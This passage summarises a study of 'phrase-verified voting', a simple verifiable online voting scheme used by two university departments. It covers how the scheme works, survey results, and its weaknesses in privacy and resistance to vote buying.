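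*Phrase-Verified Voting* (Blanchard, Robucci and colleagues, 2021) describes a replacement that two departments tried. The departments wanted every member to be able to check that the count was right and included their own vote, without anyone learning how the others had voted. The university also needed a list of who had and had not voted. The system had to be simple enough to learn in a few minutes, so it could not require members to understand cryptography.

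It uses ordinary online forms:

1. Members log in with their university accounts, but the voting form does not record who they are. Each enters yes, no or abstain, along with two words of his or her own choosing.
2. After voting closes, staff send all the members a list of the votes, grouped by choice and numbered, with each voter's two words beside the vote.
3. Each member finds his or her own words, checks the totals, and confirms both on a second form that does record names.
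4. A second trusted person, from outside the department, receives the same records and checks that nobody has altered them.

A change to someone's vote would show up in step 3 if that person checked, so both committees made checking compulsory. Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters would reveal any votes that staff had added.

The departments used the system for 26 binding votes, with 8 to 26 people voting each time. Of the 43 members who took part, 18 answered a survey. Compared with voting by email, they rated the system 4.5 out of 5 for trust in the result and for privacy, and 4 out of 5 for ease of use. Their main complaint was that staff took five to ten minutes to prepare each list. Some members knew the system's designers, which may have made them kinder to it.

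Absent members had less privacy. They voted before the meeting, so their votes came first in the staff's records, and usually only a few members voted early. If two members voted early and both voted no, the staff knew how each had voted. Members who used the same two words all day also let their colleagues connect their votes on a candidate's teaching, research and service.

A more serious drawback of the two words is that they let a member prove how he or she voted. Someone offering a bribe can tell a member to vote yes with the words "purple anchor" and then look for them on the list. Blanchard and colleagues say the system is unsuitable where people are likely to try this. They suggest having a computer pick the words at random so a briber cannot dictate them. But a member who wants to sell a vote could still tell the briber the words before the list comes out, and the briber would need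 only one friend on the committee to check them.
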